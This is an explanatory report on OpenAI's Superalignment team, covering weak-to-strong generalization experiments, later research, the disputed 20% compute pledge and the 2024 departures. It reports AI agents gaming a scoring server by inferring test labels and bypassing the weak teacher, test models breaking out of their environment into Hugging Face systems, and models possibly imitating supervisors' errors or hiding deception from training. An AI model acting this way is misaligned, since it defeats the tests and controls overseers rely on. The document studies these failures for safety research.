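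Reward models improved when the team first trained the student to reproduce the conversations in the preference data, without telling it which replies people had preferred. PGR rose by around 10 to 20 points. It reached 30–40% when the researchers also stopped training at the best moment, because students tended to improve at first and then get worse as they learned their teachers' errors. But the researchers could find that moment only by checking against the correct answers, a method they called cheating.

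Leike had hoped that models would generalise from questions people can check to questions they can't. In a separate chess experiment, the team trained models on correct answers to easy puzzles only. The models got better at somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than models without this training, and sometimes slightly worse. Large models trained on easy language questions often did well on harder ones.

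### Where the analogy breaks

Burns and colleagues were open about the differences between their experiment and the real problem, and they tested some of them.

The most serious limitation concerns imitation. Larger students copied their teacher's mistakes less, even though the training rewarded copying them, and this is a large part of why the students did well. But it may be an accident of the set-up. Language models are first trained to predict what people write, not what small language models write, so a superhuman model could probably work out exactly which mistakes a human supervisor would make. It could then learn to say whatever its supervisor would say and get an excellent training score.

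To test how much imitation mattered, the team made it trivially easy by adding a sentence to each question that gave the teacher's answer and asked for the student's. Average PGR fell from roughly 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from roughly 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss. In another test, the team gave students several sets of labels with the same number of errors in different places. When the errors were random, students were much more accurate than the labels. But students tended to quickly pick up errors that followed an easily learned pattern, such as mislabelling all the longest questions.

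Leike's example of the missed security flaw is a patterned error, since human raters do not miss bugs at random. The added-sentence experiment is the paper's best evidence that the encouraging results might not carry over to people.

The other acknowledged difference is that the models had already read a lot of human writing about the tasks. Their training data included science questions and chess games, so that knowledge was probably easy to draw out. Superhuman knowledge would not appear in human writing. The photograph experiment partially tested whether this mattered. Its newer classifiers had never seen a labelled image before the experiment, and they still recovered around half the gap.

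The paper also lists the assumptions that a wider plan based on the method would need. Models must not already be deceptive after their first round of training. AI must improve gradually enough for moderately superhuman models to finish the alignment work, and the gap between supervisor and student must not be too large (the example given is a factor of 10,000 in effective compute). The team did not claim that these assumptions were true, and called for work to validate them.

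### Critiques, interpretability and grants

Besides studying how to get good behaviour from models despite poor supervision, as in weak-to-strong generalization, the team tried to improve the supervision by training models to write critiques. In June 2024, a month after the team closed, Nat McAleese, Leike and colleagues published *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They had asked contractors to insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and trained a GPT-4-based critic to find them. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the critic's comments to human-written ones 63% of the time. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless.

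Those errors are a real example of the failure Leike worried about. The critic also sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it found about as many bugs as the critic alone, with fewer false alarms, so the combination was better than either. The experiment did not show whether this holds once people can no longer tell real bugs from invented ones.

Interpretability research offered a way to check a model without relying on its answers. In May 2023, shortly before the team's launch, OpenAI researchers including Leike had GPT-4 write a short explanation of what each of the 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2 responds to. They then had GPT-4 predict each neuron's activity from its explanation alone, and scored the explanation by how well the prediction matched the neuron's real activity. Most explanations scored badly, and only about a thousand scored 0.8 or higher.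 One difficulty is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is one way around this. It is a second network that learns to represent a model's internal activity as a combination of features, drawn from a large set with only a few active at any time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. In June 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues, again including Leike and Sutskever, described one with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the compute. The reconstruction therefore left out much of what GPT-4 was doing, so a search for deception among the features could fail to find it.

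OpenAI also funded outside research on the problem through *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme run with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The programme offered between $100,000 and $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individuals. Graduate students could apply for fellowships of $150,000, half of it for compute and other research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. About 2,700 applied, and OpenAI made 50 awards worth $9.895 million in total, or just under $200,000 each on average. Fewer than one in fifty applicants succeeded, so the programme was evidently limited more by money than by lack of interest.

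### What later researchers found

OpenAI released the code for weak-to-strong generalization with the paper, so anyone with two models of different sizes could try it, and many did. Part of the later work is theoretical, and according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), it is mostly about when a student will outperform its teacher. One answer is that the gain depends on misfit, the extent to which the student fails to reproduce its teacher's labels. This agrees with what the team saw when it made the teacher easy to imitate. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, caution that much of this theory is abstract and does not guarantee the effect under the training methods people use in practice.

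Other researchers have tried to discard the bad labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the student trains on its own answer when it appears able to answer correctly, and on the teacher's label otherwise. This beat training on all the teacher's labels on three of OpenAI's language benchmarks. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate from the teacher's internal activity whether its answer was right, then kept only the labels the network rated highest. In one test of general knowledge, the teacher scored 43.1%. The student scored 73.8% before this training, 74.7% after training on unfiltered labels, 80.9% after training on filtered labels, and 81.2% after training on correct answers.

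These figures also expose a weakness in PGR. By OpenAI's formula, the student had "recovered" about 81% of the gap before the teacher had taught it anything, because it was already the better model. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measured improvement from the untaught student, which is a fairer test of the teaching. This gives 12% for the unfiltered labels and 96% for the filtered ones. But the filter has to be trained on some correct answers, and for superhuman work those would be available only for the easier tasks. A filter trained on one set of multiple-choice questions also worked on another, but it did worse when the kind of task changed, such as from multiple choice to chess.

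*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) combines the team's two approaches. The weak model comments on the strong model's answers instead of supplying labels. The strong model uses the comments to revise its answers, and is then trained to produce the better versions without help. The comments only need to point in a useful direction, which is easier for a weak supervisor than giving a correct verdict.

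Burns and Leike went further after moving to the rival AI company Anthropic, where they helped develop a method that needs no supervisor. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model label a dataset itself by searching for labels that do not contradict one another and that the model can predict from each other. On tests of truthfulness and mathematics, training on these labels worked as well as training on correct answers. On a task that people do poorly, guessing an author's gender from a blog post, the method reached 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for human annotators. The researchers also used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. On average, the assistant matched a version trained with human labels, doing better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and coding.

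The same researchers built a case in which the method had to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to infer this rule and did no better than chance. The method brings out whichever concept is most natural to the model, so people who want a different one have to specify it.

The failure was easy to see with poems, but Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied messier cases in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They took mathematics problems with one right and one wrong solution, and added a remark that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When the task was to identify which political statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning. No technique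 was reliable across all their tests. They did not test weak-to-strong training itself, but noted that it uses similar confidence losses. They warned that where nobody has the right answers, an inadequate method could go unnoticed until it failed catastrophically.

The highest scores so far have come from AI systems doing the research. Leike's team at Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a weak model, a strong model and a server that returned a PGR for each attempt. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, compares the agents with two people who spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat preferences. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported that the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the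 code score was still twice the human result.

This is recognisably the automated alignment researcher that Leike had wanted mostly finished by mid-2026, applied to a problem from his old team's first paper. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They thought their implementation might be at fault, since they had tried only one simple way of getting the model's opinion.

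The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher. Agents working on code ran the programs to check whether they worked. Others changed one answer at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct test labels. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They caught the cheating and disqualified the results, but they had the advantage of an answer key, full logs and a problem they understood well. Anthropic wrote that the success did not make the models general-purpose alignment scientists, because it had chosen a problem with a single objective score, which most alignment problems lack.

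In August 2026 Anthropic reported a follow-up on ten alignment failures, including deception. Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap between the original model's deception score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for human researchers' methods. The fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones Claude had practised on. That is useful evidence about the next model, but 4.7 is far below the factor of 10,000 in the Superalignment team's assumptions.

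Weak-to-strong training now works very well on small models and tasks with known answers, sometimes as well as perfect supervision. The published attempt to apply one of its best new methods to a commercial model brought no clear gain. The unsupervised assistant comes closest to success at that scale, but it depends on the model having already learned the right concept.

### What rehearsal offered

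Burns and colleagues at OpenAI described the first-try problem. They wrote that their difficulty was studying "a problem that is not yet a problem", and that people must solve it beforehand because a single failure with a superintelligence could be catastrophic.

Customer feedback could not have produced the findings on reward models. In the team's analogy, customers are the weak teacher. Even a billion of their ratings would not show how much better the model might have done under a supervisor who understood more, because customers would need that supervisor's understanding to judge the difference. In the laboratory, the researchers could score both teacher and student against the correct answers, so they could measure a failure that would have gone unnoticed in use. They could also repeat the failure without harming anyone, using larger students and worse teachers to see whether it grew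 or shrank, whereas a release gives a company one model at a time, with whatever supervision its users provide.

Rehearsal was less useful for meeting the third condition, that a failure should resemble what the next, stronger system will do. The student models in these experiments had nothing to gain by getting an answer wrong. The plan assumed that models would not be deceptive to begin with, so the results are little evidence of how a model would behave if it understood its training and was trying to get through it unchanged. Leike had planned to build deceptive models to study that case, and weak-to-strong generalization was not a substitute for them.

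Every success also depended on the answer key, which the researchers used to check whether a method had worked, decide when to stop training, and later identify which of the automated researchers had cheated. The paper leaves open whether anyone can reliably estimate a student's errors without correct labels. Until somebody can, a developer could apply the best of these methods to a superhuman model, get confident and consistent answers, and have no way to tell whether the model was giving its own best judgement or closely imitating its supervisors.

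## Did the team get the computing power it was promised?

The team almost certainly did not get the computing power it was promised, if the promise meant what the team's members took it to mean. People who worked on the team or close to it have told journalists that it got far less than a fifth of OpenAI's compute, and none of the resulting articles includes a higher figure from the company. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its written promise, because the wording set no schedule and a year later the company was describing the pledge differently.

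### What people close to the team reported

The first detailed account, Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024), appeared in Fortune on 21 May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike resigned. It drew on about six people who knew how the team worked, all of whom said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI does not seem to have set aside a separate budget for the pledge. It decided the team's share in its regular quarterly reviews of compute allocation.

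Researchers who needed more computing power between reviews could ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for a new project. Kahn's sources said that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

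According to one source, nobody had defined how to count the 20%. The team never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. That made the pledge nearly useless for planning, because OpenAI could leave most of the computing power until 2027.

The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five supported Leike's public complaint that the team had been "struggling for compute" and said that access got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and the company rehired him. One said the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be partly right, since an existing shortage could have worsened. But if the team already lacked chips in its first months, Sutskever's loss of influence after November cannot fully explain the shortage. The disagreement also makes it a little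 less likely that the sources had agreed on a story together.

Kahn's sources gave no figure for how much compute the team received. A figure appeared in April 2026, in a New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The newsletter Tech Brew gave the same figures, but it was summarising the New Yorker article and isn't independent evidence.

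The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, but its denial, as Farrow and Marantz report it, does not mention the 1–2% figure. This does not mean that the company accepts the figure.

Farrow and Marantz also write that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If she said this, it is the most damaging evidence in either article. Had OpenAI planned to deliver most of the compute later, she would more naturally have asked Leike to wait. Her reported reply suggests that at least one senior executive did not expect the company to deliver at all. It does not show what Altman believed when OpenAI made the pledge, and Murati may have reached her view only after seeing how many chips ChatGPT needed. The conversation was private, and the account may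 be Leike's, since he spoke to the magazine by name.

### How much is 1–2%?

The two articles measure the team's compute against different totals. Kahn's sources used what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, as the pledge did. The New Yorker's figure is a share of "the company's compute", which presumably means everything OpenAI had while the team existed, including the chips it bought after July 2023.

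The table shows the share of OpenAI's total compute that each of the three schedules mentioned by Kahn's source would have required. It counts the July 2023 stock as 100 units and assumes that OpenAI's total doubled every year. Nobody has reported that growth rate, which was chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. For the third schedule, the table assumes 1.5 units a year at first and the remaining 15.5 in the last year.

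| Year of the pledge | Total compute (units) | 20 units every year | 5 units every year | 1.5 units for three years, then 15.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Second | 200 | 10% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| Third | 400 | 5% | 1.25% | 0.4% |
| Fourth | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 1.9% |

The team lasted ten months, so only the first row applies to it. If OpenAI owed 20 units every year, 1–2% was at most a tenth of what it owed. If it owed 5 units, the team got between a fifth and two fifths of that. On the back-loaded schedule, the team got about the right amount.

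The company's total compute would have grown during the year rather than jumping at the end. If it doubled smoothly, it would have averaged about 135 units over the team's ten months, and 1–2% of that is 1.4 to 2.7 units, still well short of 5. For 2% to equal 5 units, the total would have had to average two and a half times its July 2023 level, which is conceivable for a company buying chips as fast as it could. For 1% to be enough, the total would have had to average five times that level, which is much harder to believe.

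Two other complications make the shortfall look worse. Leike had said that "secured" compute included chips on order. If half the 100 units had not yet arrived, OpenAI was running on 50 in July 2023, and 1–2% of those would be at most one unit. The age of the chips could also matter. If half of a company's chips are new and each new chip does three times the work of an old one, a team with 2% of the chips, all of them old, has only 1% of the computing power. The New Yorker's sources may have allowed for this in their estimate, or they may have just counted chips.

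On the least generous reading of its pledge, OpenAI could have delivered the whole amount by giving the problem a steady 1.3% of its compute over the four years. This is the most awkward result for the company's critics. With yearly doubling, OpenAI would have 100, 200, 400 and 800 units, or 1,500 units of annual use in total, and the two smaller schedules in the table each require 20 of those.

The 1–2% figure is therefore compatible with the literal words of the pledge, even though it looks like proof of a broken promise. There is little reason to think that OpenAI was following such a plan. Nobody in either article describes one, Murati's reported reply counts against it, and the company closed the team with more than three years of the pledge left to run. Hardly anyone who heard "20%" in 2023 would have guessed that 1.3% might be enough to meet the pledge. Even Leike dropped the qualification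 at times. In a post from the week of the launch, quoted by AIwire, he wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

Farrow and Marantz estimated that the promised share was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. On that basis, even 1–2% of the July 2023 stock would have been worth at least $50–100 million, five to ten times what OpenAI put into its grants for outside researchers. The team had considerably more resources than almost any academic laboratory, but it also had a much larger job, since its plan depended on eventually running automated researchers on a vast amount of compute.

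### The pledge a year later

On 22 July 2024, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii and four other US senators wrote to Altman with questions about OpenAI's safety and employment practices. They first asked whether the company planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". They wanted to know what steps it was taking if so, or the actual percentage if not. In a footnote they cited OpenAI's original announcement and Kahn's article.

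The senators had already restated the pledge loosely. They wrote "AI safety" where OpenAI had promised work on superintelligence alignment, and they didn't mention that the pledge covered only compute secured by July 2023. They also asked for a percentage only if the answer was no.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company was keeping its promise. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) described this as a promise to put 20% of its computing resources into safety-related research over multiple years. In his letter, Kwon applied the 20% only to resources that OpenAI "had secured", and said the company had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across OpenAI, not just one team. Altman made the same point in a post on 1 August, which NDTV reproduced. He wrote that "as we said last july", OpenAI was committed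 to giving at least 20% of the computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company".

The 2024 wording was broader than OpenAI's pledge of July 2023, which promised the compute for one problem, the alignment of superintelligence. Altman and Kwon were right that the pledge was not to a single team, and both Kahn and the New Yorker went beyond its text when they said the compute was promised to the Superalignment team. But the 2023 announcement described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on making models like ChatGPT safer and on dangers such as misuse, bias and disinformation. Under the 2024 wording, OpenAI could count that existing work toward the pledge as well.

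Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI used 2 units of computing power on aligning superintelligence and 18 on testing, filtering and monitoring its products. It would have delivered all 20 units under the 2024 description of the pledge, but only 2 under the 2023 text. OpenAI would have used many of the other 18 without any pledge, because it has to test a model before selling it and customers do not want a chatbot that insults them. To the extent that a pledge covers work a company would do anyway, it need not change how the company allocates its computing power.

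The broader wording also makes the team's reports less conclusive, because its members could say how little computing power they received but not how much OpenAI used for everything it might call safety. Kwon's answer and the 1–2% figure can therefore both be true.

Altman's post also left out the other limit. Read literally, "the computing resources" could mean everything OpenAI had. In the fourth year of the example above, a fifth of everything would be 160 units, but OpenAI would owe only 20 on the most generous of the three schedules. Altman probably did not mean to promise eight times as much, and more likely wrote casually and dropped the qualifier that Kwon's letter kept. Still, a reader could easily have concluded that a fifth of OpenAI's machines were working on safety.

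Constantin (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that a new system for monitoring OpenAI's riskiest work added about 20% to the computing power that work used. This is a different quantity from the 20% OpenAI pledged. If the system covered half of the company's computing, for example, it would use about 9% of the new total. It would plainly count as a company-wide safety effort, but it would be much harder to count as research on aligning superintelligence, because it supervises the systems OpenAI is already building.

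### Room for work without a product

OpenAI brought in that monitoring after models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. It also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. So OpenAI has been willing to spend a great deal of compute on safety after an obvious failure, whereas the Superalignment team was asking for compute before there had been a failure of the kind it studied.

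It is hard for a team working on future systems to get computing power through a quarterly budget. When a product has too few chips, the service slows down and customers complain the same day, but when the research team has too few, an experiment doesn't get run and only the people who wanted the result notice. The harm may appear years later, when a developer needs a method that nobody had time to test. A manager who compares the two requests every three months will tend to favour the product each time, even if he believes the research matters.

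The pledge could have corrected for this if OpenAI had set aside particular machines or a yearly amount of computing power in advance, and given someone the authority to insist that the team receive it. According to Kahn, OpenAI did neither, so the team competed for chips much as it would have without a pledge.

Every research group at an AI company wants more chips than it gets, and neither article reports how often OpenAI refused flex requests from other teams. If it refused nearly every team, the refusals are evidence of a shortage, and only weak evidence about the company's priorities. But a shortage would not excuse OpenAI from keeping its pledge, because reserving compute for a purpose makes a difference only when there is not enough for everyone.

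The flex requests show that the researchers already wanted to run more than their budget allowed, and one of Kahn's sources said that the shortage had stopped them from pursuing their more ambitious ideas. Even so, it might have been sensible to start small. The team had about 25 people when it closed, and a group that size would have struggled to make good use of a fifth of the company's compute in its first year. The researchers could have tried their ideas on small models and waited for the large allocation until they had a method worth scaling up. Providing 1–2% in the first year would have been easy to defend if OpenAI had told the team that this was the plan.

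The source did not say which ideas, and nothing in the reporting establishes that they included Leike's plan to build deceptive models and test whether the team could catch them. The team did publish its weak-to-strong experiments within six months of its launch. We can only guess how much more it would have learned with ten times the compute.

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their equity in OpenAI, or both. The company's exit agreements allowed it to take back vested equity from former employees who criticised it, though Altman said that he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. The sources were probably sincere, since they believed they were risking so much money by speaking.

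The sources could be sincere and still be wrong about the numbers. Researchers would know what their own team was able to run, but to work out its percentage they would also need the company's total, which they may have known only roughly or secondhand. Because the team was so small, some of the four people who spoke to the New Yorker may also have been among Kahn's six sources, so there may be fewer than ten witnesses in all. Team members also wouldn't necessarily have known if executives had plans for the later years.

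The claim that the team received only a small share of OpenAI's compute is well supported, whatever the exact percentage. Two investigations nearly two years apart reached that conclusion, and Leike complained of the shortage under his own name. The evidence that OpenAI deliberately withheld compute from the team to use it for products is weaker, because it rests on the researchers' inferences about other people's decisions. OpenAI did support work without a near-term product use, providing salaries, a public launch and tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing, but it apparently did not protect that support when chips were scarce. OpenAI could publish its quarterly allocations from July 2023 to May 2024, which would show how scarce chips were and who got them instead.

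## What did the departing researchers say?

Leike complained about much more than computing power. On 17 May 2024, the day after he left OpenAI, he wrote that the company was not on course to be ready for its own next models. Several colleagues who left that year gave other reasons. Some gave none, but their silence is hard to interpret because OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged former staff from criticising the company.

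### Who left

| Date (2024) | Who | Work at OpenAI | How they left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February | William Saunders | Superalignment team | Resigned |
| April | Leopold Aschenbrenner | Superalignment team | Dismissed over an alleged leak |
| April | Pavel Izmailov | Reasoning research, earlier Superalignment | Dismissed over an alleged leak |
| April | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research | Resigned |
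| 14 May | Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-leader of Superalignment | Resigned |
| 16 May | Jan Leike | Co-leader of Superalignment | Resigned |
| 5 August | John Schulman | Co-founder, worked on training and alignment | Resigned |
| 23 October | Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | Resigned |
| November | Rosie Campbell | AGI Readiness team | Resigned |

Aschenbrenner and Izmailov did not choose to leave, so their departures do not show that they had lost faith in OpenAI. Aschenbrenner later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a document about safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers after removing anything sensitive. He had also sent board members a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and he believed this contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI disputed his description of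 its security and said that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and outsiders cannot settle the disagreement without seeing the document.

In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) also listed several people who had left since May, including Collin Burns, the first author of the weak-to-strong paper. Kokotajlo told Goldman that nobody had coordinated the departures and people were "sort of individually giving up".

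His estimate is rough, since he had left four months earlier. Some of the 30 would probably have left in any year, and he said that some who stayed had joined other teams where they could do similar work. But a group of 30 that loses nearly half its members within months, including its most senior people, will struggle to continue a four-year research plan.

### Leike's complaint

Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they "finally reached a breaking point". He thought OpenAI should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models. The neglected areas he listed were security, monitoring, preparedness, safety, adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to people who try to make it misbehave), alignment, confidentiality and effects on society.

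Most of the areas Leike listed have little to do with superintelligence. Security includes stopping thieves from copying a model, and monitoring means watching what a model does while people use it. Iterative deployment needs both, because a company cannot learn from misuse it doesn't see or withdraw a model that somebody has stolen. Leike was therefore accusing OpenAI of neglecting its own safety method, iterative deployment, as well as the research meant to cover that method's limits. An executive's belief that superintelligence was decades away could justify refusing chips to the Superalignment team, but not failing to prepare for next year's model.

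Leike's concerns seem to have widened after the team's launch. In 2023 he told Wiblin that making models immune to jailbreaks would not necessarily help much with the hard problems. By 2024 he said OpenAI should do much more work on several things, including adversarial robustness.

In his most quoted line, Jan Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He did not name a product, describe an unsafe release or give any figures, perhaps because of his duty of confidentiality. He was very well placed to judge, but others can check little of what he said. He also did not argue against releasing models. He urged the staff who remained to "ship" a change of culture, and eleven days later he joined Anthropic, which also sells access to its models.

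### The reply from Altman and Brockman

Altman first agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and promised a longer post, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Brockman published that post on 18 May and signed it "Sam and Greg".

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI had raised awareness of AGI's risks, helped to develop ways of testing models for catastrophic abilities, and kept improving GPT-4's behaviour with lessons from deployment. They expected the future to be harder than the past, because people would soon use systems that take actions on their behalf. Making those systems safe would take "an enormous amount of foundational work", including solutions to problems such as scalable oversight. They did not know when such systems would meet OpenAI's safety standard, and said it was fine if meeting it delayed releases. They argued that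 the company needed a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful thought at every step and world-class security, because nobody can imagine every future scenario.

Altman and Brockman's willingness to miss launch dates answers part of Leike's complaint. It is the right remedy if OpenAI had put products ahead of safety to meet those dates. They also accepted that past methods would not be enough and promised to continue safety research "targeting different timescales".

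Altman and Brockman did not mention the pledge of computing power or explain why the Superalignment team had struggled to get chips. Delaying a release cannot make up for research that nobody has done. A company delays a model when a test gives a bad result or somebody raises a credible worry. The model in Leike's 2023 example has learned to write only the bugs that people miss. Unless researchers had already built a test that detects those bugs, the model would pass, and OpenAI would have no reason to wait. Altman and Brockman also said that a delay would be acceptable, but not what result would require one or who could insist on it.

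Developers' inability to foresee how a system will fail is also a weaker argument for iterative deployment than it looks. They should watch the system closely once people start using it, but they should also invest in defences that work against many different failures, such as good monitoring and tight security, before they know which failure to expect. Leike asked for roughly this. Altman and Brockman named scalable oversight as something OpenAI needed for its coming products, which made the Superalignment team's work look more urgent than it had a year earlier.

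### Sutskever's confidence and the exit agreements

Sutskever, by contrast, used his farewell to call OpenAI's progress "nothing short of miraculous". He wrote that he was confident it would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" under its current leaders, whom he named. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported this alongside Leike's resignation, which came days later. In January 2025, Nolan (2025) noted that Sutskever had still not publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety.

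Sutskever's statement would be good evidence for OpenAI if taken at face value, since he led the same team as Leike and had known the company since its founding, but people are usually polite when they leave. According to KTVU's *Live updates* from a 2026 trial, described below, a lawyer questioning Altman said that Sutskever had told OpenAI's board in November 2023 that Altman showed a pattern of lying. Altman disputed the lawyer's account of what his critics had said. If Sutskever did say it, the confidence he expressed publicly six months later is hard to take literally.

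In June 2024 Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. The company said this would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. It also meant doing without the feedback from earlier products that OpenAI relied on. Sutskever later moved partway back towards OpenAI's position. In November 2025 he told Patel that he now put more weight on deploying AI incrementally, because people find it hard to imagine systems that do not yet exist.

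The farewell messages of May 2024 also call for caution because departing staff may have had a financial reason not to criticise OpenAI. The company paid its staff partly in equity, a stake in the company that they earned over several years. On 17 May, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked people who left to sign an agreement never to criticise it or disclose that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose equity they had already earned.

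Kokotajlo refused to sign. He believed that he was giving up about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Piper then published company documents from April 2023 that gave OpenAI this power and carried Altman's signature. The signature does not prove that he knew, since a chief executive may well sign long legal documents without studying each clause, but it does make him responsible for what they contained. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the ban on criticizing the company, unless the company had also promised not to criticize them.

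The agreements distorted the public record in two ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 safety researchers leave a company, ten of them because they think it is reckless. If nine of those ten sign and keep quiet, the public hears from only one critic and underestimates how common the criticism is. That critic was willing to risk a fortune to speak, so he probably feels more strongly than the other nine, and the public might overestimate how strongly the typical critic holds the view.

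OpenAI's restrictions may have kept Saunders from criticising the company at first. When he announced his resignation on an online forum and someone asked why he had quit, he replied "no comment". After OpenAI lifted the restrictions, he criticised it on a podcast and before the US Senate. He may have had other reasons to wait, but his first answer did not mean he was content with the company.

OpenAI's release also made later praise more informative. Schulman wrote in August 2024 that he was going to Anthropic to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on research. He said he was not leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment. He was joining a competitor and could have left this out, so his statement is better evidence for OpenAI than Sutskever's. But his experience may have differed from the Superalignment team's, because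 much of his work improved ChatGPT and so had a commercial case that theirs lacked.

### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and six of those signed anonymously. Kokotajlo and Saunders signed by name.

They argued that AI companies know much about their systems' abilities and risks that they do not have to share with the public. Employees are among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements prevent them from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws help only a little because they mainly protect people who report crimes, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories were legal.

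The signatories asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks or punishing it by withholding money people had earned. They wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to a company's board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies to let staff discuss risks publicly as long as the staff protected trade secrets. Their most demanding request was that companies not retaliate against someone who reveals confidential information about a risk after other channels have failed.

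This last request is risky because an employee could misjudge a danger or reveal details that help a competitor or a criminal. The signatories tried to limit the risk by making publication a last resort and accepting that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and that its staff already had an anonymous hotline.

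The proposals matter for iterative deployment because users see only the models a company releases. If an unreleased model deceives its testers, or a manager ignores a failed safety test, only insiders know. OpenAI was asking the public to trust what it learned from each release, but it discouraged people who had watched that process from saying it was going badly. Ending the ban on criticism helped, but former employees still could not freely describe confidential incidents. This may be one reason so many of their statements express alarm without giving an example.

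### Resources, trust and readiness

The complaint about resources came mostly from the Superalignment team. Leike said his researchers had been "sailing against the wind" and that a shortage of compute made crucial research harder and harder. Saunders similarly told the Senate that the team's leaders and many of its main researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

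Some researchers had concerns that more computing power would not have resolved. Kokotajlo said he quit because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI, and Saunders said he had lost faith that it would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. A person with inside knowledge told Sigal Samuel of Vox that trust in Altman had collapsed "bit by bit, like dominoes falling one by one".

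Distrust is harder to assess than a shortage of chips because it concerns what people would do in a situation that has not arisen. It also matters more for problems that must be solved on the first try. If a company breaks a promise to fix a rude chatbot, customers will complain again next month. But a promise to hold back a dangerous superintelligence might be tested only once, so the people relying on it would have no earlier chance to see whether the company keeps it.

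Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI but not ready "to handle all that entails". He described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about AGI's risks, and said the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. He also thought ordinary incentives could produce this without anyone acting in bad faith. People at an AI company get their sense of what is reasonable from their colleagues, and they all benefit if the company wins, so they tend to conclude that its winning would be good for humanity.

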